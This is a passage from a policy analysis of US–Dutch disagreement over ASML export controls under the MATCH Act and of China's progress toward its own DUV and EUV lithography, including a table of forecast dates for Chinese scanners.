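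ASML has told investors that it expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The dispute reached the EU's trade ministers on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in showing the allies divided, but the Dutch and European statements it quotes are on the record. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls were effective, with "no leakage".

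FDD Action complains that Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older DUV scanners and used them, with multipatterning, to make advanced chips. This does not contradict Šefčovič if the Dutch government permitted the sales. The two sides disagree more about whether Europe's rules should allow older scanners to go to China than about whether Europe enforces those rules.

### Who has more leverage

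American leverage over ASML goes well beyond any one part. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that if ASML defied the foreign direct product rule, Washington could fine the company, seize assets, or cut it off from American technology. Cymer matters most to the last threat, because ASML has no other supplier of EUV sources.

Cutting off Cymer's sources would do great harm to the United States too. Without them, ASML could not supply EUV scanners to anyone, including Intel and the factories in Taiwan that make chips for American AI companies. Europe could interrupt the same supply chain, since the scanners also need German mirrors and drive lasers. The threat may therefore be more useful to Washington as a warning than as a policy. ASML presumably knows this, which makes a threat of fines more believable.

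Dutch leverage against Washington is mostly political so far. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that if the bill became law, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit its effects, possibly through countermeasures (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). A week later, French President Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*). The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law for such cases, permits tariffs and other trade restrictions. Before the EU can use it, at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 per cent of the population, must agree that coercion has occurred. By the end of November, six governments, including the Dutch, had openly taken a side.

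ASML could also try to design American parts out of its machines. Khan warned of this in a 2021 brief, citing the satellite industry. Foreign satellite manufacturers had responded to broad American controls by offering products without American content, advertised as "ITAR-free" after the American arms-export regulations. He thought the risk was low if Washington used the foreign direct product rule narrowly, because Japanese firms would need a decade to replace American equipment in fields such as inspection.

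How much a redesign would help depends on the rule. Suppose the light source accounts for $18 million of the $30 million of American content in the invented scanner. If ASML bought the source outside the United States, the American share would fall from 20 to 8 per cent, and the scanner would escape a 10 per cent threshold but not a zero threshold. To escape the MATCH Act, ASML would have to remove every controlled American part and every chip made with American technology, and removing those chips is close to impossible today. A zero threshold gives ASML more reason to start replacing American parts but a much smaller reward for replacing only some of them.

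Cymer's light source is irreplaceable in EUV scanners, but the Dutch government already keeps those scanners out of China. The American and Dutch governments disagree about immersion DUV scanners, for which ASML could buy lasers from Gigaphoton instead. Washington's claim over the immersion scanners therefore has to rest mainly on its law and on the other American technology inside them. Washington could still use the EUV source to punish ASML over DUV sales, with the drawbacks already described.

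### A government stake in another light source

In December 2025 the US Commerce Department announced a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a California start-up, in return for equity. xLight is developing a free-electron laser for EUV lithography. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light, and rows of magnets then make them swerve side to side so they emit light at a chosen wavelength. One laser could in principle supply several scanners.

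If the design worked, it would change who makes the EUV source. It produces 13.5 nm light directly, so it needs neither tin droplets nor TRUMPF's carbon dioxide laser. A source made by an American company in which Washington holds shares would replace a joint German and American product, and ASML would no longer own the source in its scanners.

The stake in xLight would add little to Washington's legal powers. American export law already covers what Cymer ships from San Diego, and owning shares in a supplier would not let the government license a Dutch company's sales. xLight would still depend on ASML for the scanner and on Zeiss for the mirrors, and ASML's decision in September 2026 to stay with tin plasma suggests it is in no hurry to switch. A new EUV source would also not affect immersion scanners, which the MATCH Act mostly concerns.

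## The record of the controls and forecasts of Chinese substitutes

Saif Khan predicted in his 2019 brief for CSET that without foreign equipment, China's chip factories would eventually fall back to the 90 nm node at best. This is untested because China never lost the equipment. The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV scanners to China since 2019, but ASML kept shipping ArF immersion scanners, and SMIC uses them with multipatterning to make 7 nm chips for Huawei.

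Khan's premise that Chinese toolmakers were far behind held up for at least six years. Chris McGuire testified to a US House subcommittee in 2025 (*Protecting the Foundation*) that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably still do no better than 90 nm. McGuire helped develop export controls at the White House and the State Department and wants stricter ones. It is too early to judge CSET's 2021 forecast that China would need a decade or more to make competitive equipment.

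### The immersion gap

China bought 15 to 20 of ASML's immersion scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, by McGuire's figures. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, give the same 2024 total in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026). ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, so 70 per cent went to Chinese buyers. Fedasiuk and Torres blame the increase on the slow tightening of Dutch controls, which gave Chinese companies about two years to stockpile.

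Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, testified at the same hearing as McGuire that the Dutch government still let certain Chinese companies buy one older model, the NXT:1980i, for making less advanced chips (Ball, 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). He said that buyers then stockpiled the machines or moved them to more advanced production lines.

China therefore ended up facing something close to a ban on EUV alone, which Khan had thought might be too limited to matter. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022. It is working on a 5 nm process, which the American Enterprise Institute reports would cost 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with as few as 20 per cent of the chips working. McGuire said that, as of November 2025, China could not make chips more advanced than 7 nm at scale.

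### The effect on AI computing power

The controls have coincided with a large gap in computing power. The American Enterprise Institute estimates China's chip production at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the American-led supply chain. McGuire said China's best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one. He said that, on the companies' published plans, Huawei's best chip would have 4 per cent of the power of Nvidia's by the end of 2027. He added that the best American chips were also made in much greater numbers.

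It is harder to say how much of this gap is due to a shortage of scanners. By the think tank's estimate, an immersion scanner can make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, so the 90 machines bought in 2024 could make 216 million. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, or roughly 100 passes once the factory has repeated the most critical layers. That gives a ceiling of about two million wafers a year, if the machines never stopped and made nothing else. (Fedasiuk and Torres say "several million", perhaps because other scanners can print the coarser layers.)

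Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in its AI chips. Even if each wafer produced only ten working dies, Huawei would need 160,000 wafers, less than a tenth of the ceiling. The number of immersion scanners therefore probably does not limit Huawei today. Low yields are a likelier limit, as are shortages of memory and packaging, which Fedasiuk and Torres also list as bottlenecks. If so, stopping sales of new scanners would mainly restrict China's later expansion.

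Stopping maintenance could have a faster effect. McGuire said that allied companies still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei factories, and that China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. As with the 90 nm forecast, nobody has tested this prediction.

Huawei's past output is also a poor guide to what SMIC can make. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, but most used silicon that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled before American sanctions took effect.

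### Parts that still reach Chinese toolmakers

The United States partly adopted the component controls that Khan advised in 2021. It restricted components specially designed for the most advanced tools and blacklisted most Chinese toolmakers, which cut them off from American parts. But McGuire testified that its allies did not restrict sales to Chinese toolmakers in general and controlled only parts specially designed for machines they already barred from all of China. Many tools can use parts from several competing suppliers, so a Chinese company that lost an American supplier could often turn to a Japanese one.

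Ball told the subcommittee that American and allied companies could still legally sell China even some components of EUV scanners. This fits McGuire's account if those components also have other uses and so do not count as specially designed. Neither witness said whether the components included light sources. A complete EUV source would presumably count as specially designed, but it is less clear how the rules treat an argon fluoride laser from Gigaphoton.

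Even people who want tougher rules still treat component controls as a lower priority. The American Enterprise Institute report argues that Washington should restrict complete machines first and leave components to later legislation, because assembling a scanner from separately purchased parts is much harder than buying a complete one.

### China's immersion scanner

China has nevertheless begun to manufacture immersion scanners. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times that relies partly on The Information. The company has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a newer firm with ties to Huawei. Reuters' source said the machine needs more testing and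 is far from matching ASML's.

The design may also depend on a foreign part. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's scanner, which SMIC and Huawei are testing, uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, the Chinese toolmaker needed a German component and obtained it despite the existing restrictions. It is unclear whether it can obtain enough lenses for 20 machines a year.

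If these scanners work in a factory, they would weaken Washington's position in the dispute over ASML's DUV sales. SMIC would have a fallback, though a much worse one, if ASML stopped selling or servicing its machines.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China also has a prototype EUV scanner. A government project in Shenzhen finished it in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which draws on two people with knowledge of the project. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip as of Reuters' December 2025 report. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

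The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Reuters does not mention any part from Cymer, so there is no good evidence that the prototype contains one. Reuters's sources said the machine lags behind ASML's largely because the team could not get optics like those Zeiss makes.

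Engineers mattered at least as much as parts, and no control on shipments from San Diego would have prevented China from recruiting them. The sources said that reverse-engineering the scanner would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. China also recruited Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, from abroad, and his team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

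In June 2026 a rumour spread that an ASML EUV machine had reached China. The rumour was met with ridicule, according to *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026). ASML had told Reuters six months earlier that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. That does not rule out a diverted machine, but a 180-ton scanner would be hard to smuggle, and its need for regular servicing by ASML would make it even harder to use.

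### How good are the Chinese light sources?

More is public about a separate effort by Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up. In October 2026 it unveiled an EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of the components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source emits 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's current sources emit about 600 watts, 40 times as much.

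Cymer's sources had reached 11 watts in customers' factories by 2012, seven years before EUV-printed chips went on sale. At the ratio of power to throughput that ASML reported then, 15 watts would be enough for about nine wafers an hour. But Cymer's sources were already working inside scanners, whereas Langdao has shown a standalone source.

EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* gives more of the company's specifications, though the outlet could not confirm that they describe the model on display. They list a 1,000-watt drive laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. On these figures, about 1.5 per cent of the laser's power comes out as EUV light. ASML's ratio is similar, at 600 watts from a 40-kilowatt drive laser, provided both companies measure the light at the same point. Langdao's main problem may therefore be scale, because it needs a far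 more powerful laser and a source that can withstand it. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress once its source was powerful and reliable and did not cause too much contamination. Langdao has yet to show that it can produce enough power, and a run of just over 100 hours, or about four days, is limited evidence of reliability.

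Other Chinese groups are trying different designs. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* dismisses one, which heats the plasma with an electric discharge, as 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a particle accelerator, as xLight is in the United States.

Several specialists doubt that such announcements are strong evidence of chipmaking ability. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts do not expect a viable Chinese EUV scanner within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are futile. He compared Langdao's source to the work of Esol, a South Korean company whose EUV sources are used in inspection equipment. He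 said Esol could also truthfully announce that it had printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial chip production.

### A forecast from ASML's history

The most detailed public forecast is *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group best known for forecasting AI. It estimates when two Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, an immersion scanner that can make 7 nm chips and an EUV scanner that can make 5 nm chips. For each milestone, the group measured how long ASML and its customers took to get there from some early stage, then added that time to the date when China reached a comparable stage.

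| Milestone | Time taken outside China | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm immersion | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm immersion | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to a 7 nm-capable model (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
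| 7 nm immersion | 11 years, from the 2007 machines to 2018 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV | 23 years, from the EUV LLC consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV | 23 years, as above | Start of serious commercial effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration tools to 2020 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
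| 5 nm EUV | 14 years, from the 2006 demonstration tools to 2020 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The AI Futures Project offers the ranges, 2032 to 2038 for immersion and 2037 to 2044 for EUV, as base rates to be adjusted in light of other evidence. Aishengna's production plans, which became public later, might justify a small adjustment. The forecast expected Yuliangsheng's 2027 machine to resemble an ASML model from 2009, a lag of 18 years. If a scanner of that quality arrived in 2026 instead, the lag would be 17 years, and the two estimates based on the prototype would move from 2033 to 2032 and from 2036 to 2035.

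The EUV range is later than most earlier estimates but does not contradict them. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which would mean roughly 2034 to 2039. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. Even if Patel and the Shenzhen team's sources are right about 2030, EUV production at scale could still come years later, since ASML had machines that could be called "pre-commercial" from 2006 to 2019.

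### How much one company's history can show

ASML is the only company that has brought EUV to market, so the forecast is based on a single case. The width of its ranges reflects doubt about which dates to match. It does not include how much the pace might vary between national efforts, which one case is not enough to estimate. The choice of dates also matters a good deal. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding 14 years to China's 2025 prototype gives 2039, which is later than any immersion date in the table.

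The method could give a date that is too early or too late. Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV and gave up, so a forecast based on ASML alone leaves out the possibility of failure. Part of ASML's time on immersion also reflects the pace of the market more than technical difficulty, because chipmakers moved down one node at a time and had no use for a 7 nm process in 2010. A Chinese toolmaker with customers already waiting for 7 nm could aim for it directly.

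The AI Futures Project discusses other reasons China might be faster. Its engineers know which approach worked and can skip dead ends such as xenon, which ASML tried as a plasma fuel before tin. They can take apart ASML's DUV machines, hire its former staff and steal its secrets, and the state will pay for work that has no immediate buyer. AI could also help with software, simulation and the design of experiments, though physical tests would still take time. The project calls the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty, and the base rates include none of it.

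ASML also had the advantage of working with Zeiss and TRUMPF, already leaders in their fields, and with experienced chipmakers that helped it find faults. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of China's photoresist even for KrF and ArF machines, and have barely begun work on resists for EUV. Even if China developed its own light source, it might still be unable to print chips without Japanese chemicals.

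For these reasons, the late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for EUV at scale, though the uncertainty in both directions is wider than the table suggests. The best early sign of faster progress would be SMIC using Chinese scanners for regular production, because processing thousands of wafers reveals problems that a demonstration does not.

### Do the controls speed up substitution?

The main objection to the controls is that they encourage China to replace the products that give other countries leverage. Some evidence supports this. Huawei began supporting domestic toolmakers after it lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and Yuliangsheng's parent company, SiCarrier, was founded the following year. China began aggressively recruiting foreign-based chip experts in 2019, the year the Dutch government blocked EUV exports to China. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools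 have also sold far more as factories looked for alternatives to restricted equipment.

But China wanted its own lithography industry long before the export controls. The government backed SMEE from its founding in 2002, funded another lithography programme in 2008 and made domestic EUV a goal in 2015. Two decades of support produced very few sales, and China's chipmakers could buy ASML's machines for most of that time. This suggests that the work is very hard, which is the usual reply to the objection that controls encourage Chinese substitutes, but also that SMEE lacked customers. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its factory. Controls help Chinese toolmakers find customers, because a chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML has a reason to put up with a worse machine and help improve it.

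The controls have probably sped up China's efforts, but that alone does not make them counterproductive. Without the EUV ban, China might have started its own programme later, but it could have been buying ASML's EUV scanners since 2019. If the ban holds until a Chinese machine reaches commercial scale in 2037, it will have denied China the technology for 18 years, even if it brought that date forward.

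The case for the immersion controls is weaker. They gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop substitutes, but because the controls tightened slowly, those companies were able to stockpile the foreign scanners they needed in the meantime. Their engineers could also take these scanners apart and study them.
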